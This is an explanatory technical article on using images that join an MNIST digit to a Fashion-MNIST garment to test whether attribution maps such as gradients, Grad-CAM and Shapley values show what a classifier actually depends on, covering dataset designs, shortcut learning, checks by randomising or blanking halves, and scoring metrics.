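# Joined MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images as a test of whether attribution maps show what a classifier uses

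## What is a joined-image test, and how is one built?

A joined-image test checks whether an explanation of an image classifier is correct. An image classifier is a program, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "coat" or "dress". A common kind of explanation is an attribution map, which gives each pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. People usually view the map as a heat map over the picture. To build the test, an experimenter joins two small pictures from different collections, such as a handwritten digit above a garment, and makes the label depend on the garment alone. A network that does well on new joined images must depend on the garment. If the map gives high scores to the digit instead, that discrepancy needs explaining.

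The setup is artificial because we usually don't know which parts of an ordinary photograph a classifier uses, so we can't check whether a map is right. Suppose a network labels a photo "butterfly" and the map highlights the flower underneath. We can't tell from this whether the map is wrong or the network has learned to look for flowers. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that most images labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers. It also mentions a network for diagnosing pneumonia that depended on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about.

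Guessing which part of an image a network uses is unreliable even for very simple images. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on just two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge; the other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After training, the network told the two apart perfectly. *AttributionLab* then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the edge objects but fell to 50%, or chance, on the central ones. The network had therefore ignored the central objects, where most people would have expected a good map to light up, so a person judging maps by eye would have rejected a correct one.

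That person would have been judging plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. The test is meant to measure fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches what the classifier actually depends on. Measuring fidelity requires a ground truth, meaning that we must know which part of the image the classifier depends on without relying on the map.

### The maps under test

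The last layer of a classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ (0 for black, 1 for white), and $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. Nearly every attribution method divides $S_c(x)$, or changes in it, among the pixels.

The simplest recipe is the input gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount:

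$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Researchers often assume that this number shows what a network depends on. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, for example, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a collection of networks with a penalty for aligned input gradients, reasoning that networks with different gradients depend on different features.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, so that a pixel scores highly only if the logit is sensitive to it and the pixel is bright:

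$$x_i \cdot G_i(x)$$

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, brightens it step by step into the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the whole difference in logit between image and baseline. SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in raw gradient maps. It adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

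$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Grad-CAM works on an inner layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells, adds them, and keeps the positive part:

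$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The result must then be stretched back to the size of the image. On a small joined image, one stretched cell can easily cross the seam between the halves, so some spill between them is expected.

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the logit at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to unit $k$:

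$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

(This is the basic rule. Practical versions modify it, mainly to stop the denominator from getting close to zero.)

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. It covers a patch $P$ with the baseline value and records how far the logit drops:

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{P \to x'})$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who cooperated. Here the players are the $N$ pixels, and $v(T)$ is the logit when only the pixels in the set $T$ are visible and the rest sit at the baseline. The score of a pixel is its average contribution over all the sets it could join:

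$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big)$$

For an image of 1,568 pixels the number of sets is $2^{1568}$, so in practice everyone approximates.

The choice of baseline matters a lot for digits because about four fifths of the pixels in the MNIST digit collection are black. *GANMEX* (2020) gives zero, which is black, as the default baseline for integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values). Replacing black with black changes nothing, so integrated gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values with this baseline all give zero to a black region, as does gradient times input. But a network could use the empty middle of a 0 to tell it from a 1, which has ink there. None of these maps would show that the network depended on that space, though the plain gradient could.

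### Building one dataset

MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. Each dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, and divided into ten classes. Small networks can classify both accurately. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports that a network with two convolutional and two dense layers reaches 97.5% test accuracy on three of the digits and 95.9% on three kinds of garment. Both halves of a joined image should be easy enough that a network doesn't ignore one because it can't learn to classify it.

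The running example here puts zeros and ones above coats and dresses, the same classes that Kirichenko and colleagues use. The recipe goes like this:

1. Take the 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones from the MNIST training set, and the 6,000 coats and 6,000 dresses from the Fashion-MNIST training set.
2. Split the source images before joining anything. Put 5,000 of each of the four classes into the training pool and 800 of each into a held-out pool. If the same coat appeared in both pools under different digits, a network could get it right from memory.
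3. For every garment, decide which digit goes with it (the designs below differ mainly in this step), draw a digit of that kind that has not yet appeared, and stack the two. Rows 1 to 28 are the digit and rows 29 to 56 the garment, so the joined image is 56 pixels high and 28 wide, 1,568 pixels in all.
4. Write down the label: 0 for a coat, 1 for a dress, whatever the digit.

This produces 10,000 training images. The held-out pool gives another 1,600, with 400 in each of the four combinations (coat with 0, coat with 1, dress with 0, dress with 1), so the digit doesn't help predict the label there. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly reserve 20% of the training data as a held-out set with equal groups.

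The test set comes from the official test images, and the scarcest class limits its size. MNIST has only 980 test zeros, so 490 can be joined to coats and 490 to dresses, which allows 1,960 joined images in four equal groups. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) joins digits to photographs of cars and trucks and also has 490 test images in each group, presumably for the same reason.

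In this example the garment is the label-carrying half, the part of the image that can be used to predict the label. Step 3 alone determines whether the digit is a label-free half, one that gives no information about the label.

### Five designs

The table shows how many of the 10,000 training images fall into each combination under five ways of pairing and labelling.

| Design | Coat, 0 | Coat, 1 | Dress, 0 | Dress, 1 | Label follows |
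|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent halves | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Garment |
| Redundant halves | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | Garment and digit alike |
| 95% agreement | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 4,750 | Garment |
| Swapped positions | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Garment, on top in half of the images |
| Two label rules | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Garment for one classifier, digit for another |

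When the two halves are independent, a coin flip decides which digit appears. A classifier that looked only at digits would be right half the time on new images, so any classifier that clearly beats 50% depends on the garment. We know this from how the images are built, without inspecting the network. This makes the design the natural choice for catching false alarms, where a map highlights a half that carries no information about the label.

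A classifier that depends on the garment may still depend on the digit. A network with enough parameters can memorise chance pairings in 10,000 images, such as a particular handwritten digit appearing with a dress. Its logits may then shift a little when the digit changes, even though the shift never helps on new data. It is best to check for this before concluding that the attribution map is wrong.

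Redundant halves pair every coat with a 0 and every dress with a 1, so each half predicts the label perfectly. A network can then fit the training data by using the garment, the digit or any mixture of the two. Teney and colleagues call a task like this underspecified. Even if the experimenter intends the garment to be the real task, nothing in the training set indicates this. Finding out what the network depends on requires changing one half at test time and measuring the accuracy. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) follows this procedure with digits and photographs, training on images in which both parts are perfectly predictive and then breaking one of the two links in the test set. The two-image experiment in *AttributionLab* has the same structure on a smaller scale.

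Once the experimenter knows the answer, redundant halves make a sharp test of fidelity against plausibility, because the map has to follow the network's choice and not the viewer's. But they also bring out a disagreement between methods over what a score means. Take a network that is satisfied by either half. Say the logit for "dress" is 0 when both halves are black, and 6 when the garment alone, the digit alone, or both together are visible. Occlusion covers the garment, sees the logit stay at 6, and gives the garment a score of 0. It does the same for the digit. Shapley values, with the two halves as the only two players, give the garment

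$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 6) = 3$$

and the digit 3 as well. Neither calculation contains an error. Occlusion measures what the network would lose without this part, given everything else, while the Shapley value also counts what the part could do alone. So "which half does the network depend on?" can have more than one reasonable answer when the halves duplicate each other, and an experimenter who wants a clean pass or fail had better avoid networks of this kind.

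The digit and garment can also agree only partially. At 95% agreement, 4,750 of the 5,000 coats come with a 0 and 250 with a 1, and the dresses have the reverse split. A classifier that looks only at digits scores 95% on data like the training set, but 50% on the balanced test set and 0% in the two mismatched groups. Papers on shortcuts therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The 500 mismatched images are the only training images in which the garment predicts the label correctly and the digit doesn't. At 99% agreement there are 100 of them, and at 100% there are none, which is the redundant design again. Kirichenko and colleagues train classifiers at all three levels.

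Papers often call the agreement rate a "correlation", which can mislead. For two balanced yes-or-no variables that agree at a rate $\rho$, the ordinary correlation coefficient is $2\rho - 1$. An agreement rate of 95% is therefore a correlation of 0.90, and independent variables agree 50% of the time.

Partial agreement lets the experimenter vary how much a network depends on each half. A network trained at 95% agreement may well use both halves to some extent, and the experimenter can test whether the map's scores shift from one half to the other as the network's dependence does. However, the ground truth then becomes a matter of degree, which the experimenter has to measure.

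Swapping the positions of the two images guards against maps that pass the test without depending on the network. In the fixed layout the garment is always at the bottom, so a map that highlights the bottom half of every image would get a perfect score. If a coin flip decides which half goes on top in each image, the same map highlights the garment only half the time. The coin flip has to be independent of the label, otherwise the network could use position to predict it. Swapping also makes the task harder, because the network has to recognise garments in two places. This is especially hard for a fully connected network, which learns separate weights for every pixel.

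But swapping doesn't rule out a map that merely copies the picture. Garments are larger and brighter than digits, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean pixel value is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST. A map that returned each pixel's brightness would therefore place about 69% of its total score on the garment, wherever the garment was. A careless reader would mistake this for modest evidence that the method works.

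To deal with this, the experimenter uses two label rules, training one classifier to label the garment and another to label the digit on the same images with independent halves. Because the pictures are identical, any difference between the two sets of maps must come from the classifiers. A sound method must move its scores from the garment to the digit when the label changes. The brightness map fails because it gives 69% to the garment for both classifiers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) contains a similar but looser comparison. It shows attributions for Fashion-MNIST images from four networks, one trained on Fashion-MNIST, one on MNIST, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. These networks differ in far more than the label rule.

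The two halves must be independent for the test to work, as an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, in which bird and background agree in 95% of the training images. The usual task is to identify the bird, with the background as a shortcut, but they trained a network to identify the background instead. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on backgrounds alone but only 77.4% when birds were also present, because the birds caused errors. Changing the label rule therefore doesn't fully move a network's dependence from one part to the other while the parts still predict each other, so an attribution map that highlighted the bird for the background classifier could be correct.

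Of the five, using two label rules on independent halves seems to be the strongest test of a map, and an experimenter can also swap positions at the same time. It requires one extra training run.

### Where the datasets come from

Before joined images were used to test explanations, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used them to study simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easier of several predictive features. The experiment required images with an easy feature and a hard one that were equally predictive, so it used the redundant design, joining MNIST zeros to automobiles and ones to trucks. The vehicles came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and have three colour channels, so the digits were given a black border and their single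 channel was copied twice. The joined images measured 64 by 32 pixels.

They report 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs of automobiles and 5,000 of trucks, so each photograph must appear about five times in the training set, with different digits. They also tried other pairs of classes and got the same results.

Their paper also provided the basic method for finding out which part of the image a network depends on. One replaces a part with the same part from another randomly chosen image, which breaks that part's connection to the label, and then measures the accuracy again.

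Teney and colleagues added garments in 2021 with collages of four blocks, one each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All four blocks predicted the label. They also trained networks on versions in which only one block was informative and the other three were random, which is the independent design with three label-free parts instead of one. The results ranked the blocks from easiest to hardest as MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the digit is the easier half of a digit-and-garment image. The original 16 by 16 images lost much of the detail in the garments and photographs, so *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a version at 32 by 32 pixels.

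Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the plain digit-and-garment pair under the name MNIST-FashionMNIST, along with digit-and-digit and digit-and-photograph versions. They call the family "Dominoes" and credit the setup to Shah and colleagues and to a 2022 paper by Pagliardini and others. They varied the agreement rate to find out whether a network that depends on the digit has still learned something about the garment. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extended the digit-and-photograph version from two classes to ten by pairing class $k$ of MNIST with class $k$ of CIFAR-10.

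Researchers still use these datasets, mostly to test whether a training method keeps a network from depending on a shortcut. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) places a photograph above a red or green image from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The photograph determines the label, and the lower image contains two shortcuts, its colour and the dataset it came from. A method that removes only the known shortcut will therefore leave the other in place. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two standard training algorithms, Adam and stochastic gradient descent, on digits and vehicles at 99% and 95% agreement.

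Two papers from 2026 also use digits and vehicles. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) includes them among six benchmarks for shortcuts. Yazdan Parast and colleagues use 3,592 training images in each matched group and 398 in each mismatched one, so the digit and vehicle agree in 90% of images. They put the digit below the photograph. Because the layout differs between papers, anyone comparing results for "the top half of a Dominoes image" has to check which image is on top.

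Research on explanations has more often used relatives of these datasets, such as BlockMNIST, which joins a digit to a meaningless patch, and images with objects pasted onto scenes. This is probably because the standard Dominoes datasets are designed for studying shortcuts. The digit has to work as a shortcut, so the two halves are redundant or agree at a high rate. For testing attribution maps, a digit that doesn't help predict the label is better, because the way the images were made then mostly determines which half the classifier uses. In an existing Dominoes dataset, both halves predict the label, so an experimenter has to establish which half the trained network depends on before scoring any maps.

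## How can we tell which half the trained classifier uses?

We can tell from the position of the label which half a good classifier could use, but not what a particular trained network does use. Many networks can be equally accurate on the same images while depending on different parts of them, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. *AttributionLab* gives the example of a network that separates squares from circles, which could reach 100% accuracy by using the whole square or only its corners. In a more extreme case, the network in the paper's two-image experiment didn't use the central objects at all, although they predicted the label perfectly.

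That experiment had one training image per class, so it shows that a network can do this but not how often networks do. The network's 50% accuracy on the central objects comes from only two test images, so it gave both the same label.

When the halves are independent, we know an accurate network uses the garment, but not which part of it. When they are redundant, or agree 95% of the time, we also don't know whether the network uses the digit or the garment. An experimenter can then either build a network whose workings are known in advance or test a trained one.

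### Setting the weights by hand

*AttributionLab* takes the first route and skips training altogether. In its main setup, an image contains patches of several colours on a dark background, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. The first layers detect exact colour values. For a whole number $x$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

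equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise (ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero). Subtracting two of these gives a detector for one particular number:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the network adds the outputs of three such detectors and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and that count is the logit of the colour's class.

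Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally. A red pixel raises the probability of "red", and a green pixel lowers it, because the probabilities of all classes must sum to 1. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as ResNet-8, a small network of a standard type.

*AttributionLab* then compared attribution maps with the pixels known to matter, and counted a method as passing if its overlap score reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but mixed up the signs, so it failed when positive and negative scores had to match separately. LIME, which divides the image into segments and gives each one a single score, passed or failed depending on the segmentation algorithm. Grad-CAM and two other methods that produce smooth maps passed, but only for pixels that count in favour of a class, and only when compared with a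 smoothed version of the ground truth.

Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour. That colour has the value 20 out of 255 in each channel, a difference from black that a viewer would barely notice.

The test is designed so that a failure proves a method isn't reliable for all networks of this kind, but a pass on one network proves little about others. *AttributionLab* also states that its hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and the paper doesn't cover transformers, a newer type of network.

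Nobody can write by hand the weights that recognise a coat. For joined images, the nearest equivalent would be to multiply the digit half by zero before the first layer and train the rest of the network as usual. The network then couldn't depend on the digit, but the input gradient, occlusion score and Shapley value of every digit pixel would also be exactly zero, so those methods would pass the test automatically. Ordinary trained networks provide a harder and more useful test, but we have to find out by experiment what they depend on.

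### Randomising a half

To randomise a half is to make the swap that Shah and colleagues introduced. If $f$ is the classifier, $h$ the half to replace and $x'$ the randomly chosen image that supplies the new half, the randomised accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_h = \Pr\big[f(x_{h \to x'}) = y\big]$$

In the running example, this means shuffling the digits among the 1,960 test images. About half of the images receive a digit of the same class as before, so the accuracy of a network that uses only the digit falls to 50% rather than zero.

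Before concluding that a network depends on one half alone, Shah and colleagues check its accuracy, its logits, and how well the logits rank images of one class above images of the other. If the network uses only one half, randomising that half should make the logits look like a random shuffle of the originals, while randomising the other half should leave them essentially unchanged.

They applied this to four standard networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) trained on their redundant digit-and-vehicle images. All four reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits shuffled the logits, while randomising the photographs had no visible effect on the logits' distribution. This is a very strong simplicity bias, because the photographs were informative enough for GoogLeNet to reach 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify them without digits.

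Two distributions of logits can overlap even if the logits of individual images have moved, but Shah and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't involve swapping. They looked for one small change to the pixels that would ruin DenseNet121's predictions when added to every image, and 99.3% of the size of that change fell on the digit. If the photograph mattered to the predictions, more of the change would probably have fallen there.

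A network can rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. In an experiment with artificial 50-dimensional data instead of images, Shah and colleagues made one simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy at best. Each of the other features predicted it perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along each of them, so a classifier needed several cut-off points instead of one. Six networks trained on all the features scored between 94% and 95% on new data. Randomising all the complicated features left their accuracy at about 94% to 95%, while randomising the simple one reduced it to 50%. Similar networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. So an experimenter can't assume that a network uses the garment just because the garment predicts the label better than the digit does.

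Randomising has the practical advantage of keeping each half an ordinary picture of its kind, but the combination may still be new. In a redundant dataset, no training image has a coat under a 1, so a network's behaviour on such an image may be somewhat arbitrary.

### Why accuracy alone can't settle it

A toy version of the problem shows how much we can miss by looking only at accuracy. Let $a$ be the digit and $b$ the garment, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier computes a single number from $a$ and $b$. It predicts the label $+1$ if the number is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero.

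Suppose first that the halves are redundant, so $a$ and $b$ both equal the label. A classifier that computes $a$ alone gets 50% when we randomise $a$ and 100% when we randomise $b$. A classifier that computes $2a + b$ gets exactly the same scores, because $b$ can never outvote $2a$. For $a + b$, randomising $a$ leaves the two halves in agreement half the time, and the answer is then right. The rest of the time they cancel and the classifier guesses, so the total is

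$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

Randomising $b$ gives 75% as well.

The halves could instead be independent, with the label equal to the product $ab$. The label would then be $+1$ for a dress with a 1 or a coat with a 0, and $-1$ for the other two combinations. Neither half predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. A classifier that computes $ab$ is always right on intact images, and randomising either half reduces its accuracy to 50%.

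The last two columns of the table show what happens if we instead blank $a$ by setting all its pixels to zero. The result depends on whether the classifier treats a blank half as neutral (0) or as a 1 (coded $+1$).

| Classifier computes | Label | $a$ randomised | $b$ randomised | $a$ blank, treated as 0 | $a$ blank, treated as $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a = b$ | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
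| $2a + b$ | $a = b$ | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $a + b$ | $a = b$ | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| $ab$ | $ab$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two classifiers have the same accuracy under randomisation, even though one of them uses the garment on every image. On a matched image, $2a + b$ gives $\pm 3$, and on a mismatched one it gives $\pm 1$, so the garment changes how strongly the classifier favours its answer but not the answer itself. If an attribution map for this classifier put a third of its score on the garment, the map would be right, but an experimenter who had checked only accuracy would mark it wrong. Shah and colleagues also require the logits to stay unchanged, and checking this would have prevented the mistake.

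For $a + b$ and $ab$, the classifier uses both halves. With $a + b$, the halves duplicate each other and contribute equally. With $ab$, neither half has any effect without the other, so an experimenter who randomised only the digit would see 50% accuracy and might conclude that only the digit mattered. The experimenter therefore needs to randomise each half in turn. A joined-image test can give a clear pass or fail only if randomising one half reduces the network's accuracy to near chance, while randomising the other leaves accuracy close to its original value and the logits stable.

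### Blanking a half

Many papers blank a half instead of randomising it, probably because blanking takes one line of code and removes the half's information completely. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used blanking to study when a network learns to rely on a shortcut. They trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized standard network, on several kinds of joined image with redundant halves. Then they blanked the top half and measured how well the network classified images from the bottom half. The table gives averages over four training runs. KMNIST is a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and in the last row one of its two classes has a small white square in the corner.

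| Top half | Bottom half | Accuracy, both halves intact | Accuracy, top half blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | Garment | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| MNIST digit | Garment | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | KMNIST character | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| MNIST digit | KMNIST character | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | MNIST digit | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with white square | MNIST digit | 99.97% | 68.78% |

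The first two rows pair the same garments with different images, and the accuracy is almost perfect in one and close to chance in the other. Murali and colleagues ranked the difficulty of the sources by how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. The averages were 2.2 for digits, 3.9 for garments, 5 for the Japanese characters and 6.8 for photographs. In the first five rows, the network does well without the top half when that half is the harder one, and fails when it is the easier one. In a digit-and-garment dataset with redundant halves, the network will therefore probably use the digit.

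In the last row, the white square is the easiest feature of all, with an average of 1.1 layers, so the accuracy should have dropped to about 50%. Instead it averaged 68.78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over the four runs. Networks trained the same way evidently ended up depending on the digit to very different degrees, so an experimenter should repeat the check on the exact network whose maps are under test.

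The figures near 50% prove less than they seem to, because no training image had a blank half. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the network may treat an empty top half as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. It would then label everything "dress" and score 50%, however much it had learned about garments. Similarly, in the last column of the toy table, $2a + b$ scores 50% although it uses $b$. The two-image experiment in *AttributionLab* has the same weakness, because its test images with only a central object are made by removing the edge object.

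High accuracy after blanking can mislead in the opposite direction. Murali and colleagues take it to mean that the network relies little on the missing half. But if the network treats a blank as neutral, $2a + b$ scores 100% without $a$, and yet $a$ decides the answer whenever the two halves disagree. Something like this happened when Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. With bird and background in perfect agreement during training, accuracy in the worst group was only 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the background with plain grey, it rose to 94%. The network could recognise birds perfectly well, but a conflicting background often overrode them. (It had previously learned from ImageNet, which presumably helped with the birds.)

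*AttributionLab* measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort the evaluation of attribution methods. Its hand-built network has an optional extra part that responds to any colour outside the intended set and adds random disturbances to the count, imitating a trained network that behaves unpredictably on new kinds of input. The paper ranked attribution methods by three popular measures, which all change pixels and record the effect on the output, and compared each ranking with the true one. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Without the extra part, the correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. With it, they fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. The worst measure, Insertion, became useless, although the true importance of the pixels had not changed.

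These measures alter pixels piecemeal, so the numbers don't apply directly to blanking a whole half, but they are some evidence that randomising is the safer default. An experimenter who prefers blanking can reduce the problem by including some images with blank halves in the training set, though this means testing a slightly different network.

### Comparing logits image by image

A finer check compares the logits before and after removing a half. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) did this for digits above coats and dresses, with 99% agreement between the halves. They ran every training image through the network twice, once intact and once with the digit replaced by an average, and plotted the logit from the second run against the logit from the first. If the network doesn't use the digit, the two logits are equal and the points lie on the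 diagonal. If it uses only the digit, the logit from the second run hardly varies and the points form a flat line.

For an ordinary network, the points spread mostly along the horizontal axis and a little along the vertical one, so the network depended mainly on the digit and partly on the garment. Its accuracy in the worst group was 50.74%. For networks trained with GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the group of images with the highest error, the points lay almost on the diagonal. Their worst-group accuracy was about 85% when GroupDRO had the true groups and 87% when it had groups found automatically by XRM, the paper's own technique.

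The plot can tell apart classifiers that randomised accuracy can't. Suppose the logit is $w_a a + w_b b$, and removing the digit replaces its contribution with some constant $c$. For matched images, where $a = b$, the first logit is $(w_a + w_b)\,b$ and the second is $w_b b + c$. The points therefore lie on a line with slope

$$\frac{w_b}{w_a + w_b}$$

This is 0 for $a$ alone, one third for $2a + b$, one half for $a + b$ and 1 for $b$ alone. The constant $c$ moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. So if the network classifies the replacement as a 1, which can ruin the accuracy after blanking, the slope is still correct. Pezeshki and colleagues read their plots by eye, but a slope would be easy to compute and would give a graded ground truth instead of a yes or no.

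All this assumes that the contributions of the halves add up, and one can check that too. Take two joined images, $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, make the two mixed images from them, and compute

$$S(a,b) - S(a',b) - S(a,b') + S(a',b')$$

where $S$ is the logit. If the contributions simply add, everything cancels and the result is zero. For $S = ab$, with both halves of opposite sign in the second image, the result is $4ab$, so the interaction shows up at once. Kirichenko and colleagues found something close to additivity on Waterbirds, where the logit for the bird alone plus the logit for the background alone gave a good approximation to the logit for the whole picture. Whether a digit-and-garment network behaves the same way is something the experimenter would have to test.

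### Information the network has but doesn't use

All of these checks concern the output. A network's inner layers may also carry information about the garment that never reaches the output. Researchers describe such a network as encoding the garment without using it.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for information about the garment by retraining the last layer. They trained ResNet-20, a small network, on joined images, then froze it and fitted a new last layer to the outputs of its final convolutional layer. For this step they used held-out images in which digit and garment were independent. The new layer can only reweight what the frozen layers already compute, so if it can classify garments, those layers must already have carried information about them.

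At 100% agreement, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong, as we would expect if they used only the digit. After the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was high for digits joined to garments and for digits joined to other digits. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who tested what the output depends on, because the original networks still contained information about the garment that their output didn't use.

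A control by Kirichenko and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that the network learned about garments during training but then did not use what it had learned. They trained a network on the digit half alone, without any garments or photographs, and then retrained its last layer on complete joined images. It reached 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on photographs of cars and trucks, comparable to what they had recovered from the networks trained on complete images at 100% agreement. Features that help separate a 0 from a 1, such as edges and filled areas, apparently also help considerably in separating a coat from a dress. Training on both halves clearly helped only with the digit-and-digit images, where the result was 99%, against about 92% after training on one half.

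At 99% and 95% agreement, the networks trained on complete images did better than the control on all three datasets. These networks seem to have learned something about the lower half from the few mismatched images, even where their answers still depended mostly on the digit.

An attribution map for the "dress" logit should highlight what the network uses to compute it. If the network encodes the garment but doesn't use it, the map should leave the garment dark, even though a simple classifier attached to the inner layers could identify it. Retraining the last layer takes little compute and gives the experimenter a pair of classifiers for testing this. Both share every layer but the last, and if randomising confirms that one depends on the digit and the other on the garment, a sound attribution method must produce different maps for the same picture.

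## How is an attribution map scored against the known half?

Suppose randomising each half has shown that a network depends on the garment and not on the digit. Each attribution method then produces 1,960 maps, one for each test image. That is too many to judge by eye, so the experimenter gives each map a numerical score. The scores in this section all use the original network and unaltered images, unlike methods that involve deleting the highest-scoring pixels and retraining the network on what remains.

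### Scoring a single map

Let $e_i$ be the score that a map gives to pixel $i$, $C$ the 784 pixels of the label-carrying half, and $F$ the 784 pixels of the label-free half. The attribution share of the label-carrying half is its fraction of the total absolute score:

$$A_C = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} |e_i|}{\sum_{i \in C \cup F} |e_i|}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced this kind of ratio as "relevance mass accuracy". Their networks answered questions, such as what colour a particular sphere was, about computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid shapes. The known region was the shape that the question was about.

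The share doesn't depend on the units of the scores, so an experimenter can compare gradients with Shapley values. It also doesn't require a map to cover the whole garment. If a network recognises coats by their sleeves alone, a map that marks only the sleeves rightly gets 100%. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, include the share among their measures for this reason. But a map that puts its entire score on one garment pixel also gets 100%. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, point out that such a map would score well on their own metrics without being useful to anyone.

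Another approach is to rank the pixels by $|e_i|$, take the top $k$ as a set $T_k$, and compute the fraction that lies in the label-free half:

$$\frac{|T_k \cap F|}{k}$$

Here 0 is the best result. Arras and colleagues instead count the pixels on the correct side and set $k$ to the size of the known region. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the same measure. Only the order of the pixels matters, so a few extreme scores have little effect. For joined images, however, a smaller $k$, such as 100, makes more sense than $k = 784$, because with 784 a perfect result requires every garment pixel, including the black corners, to rank above every digit pixel.

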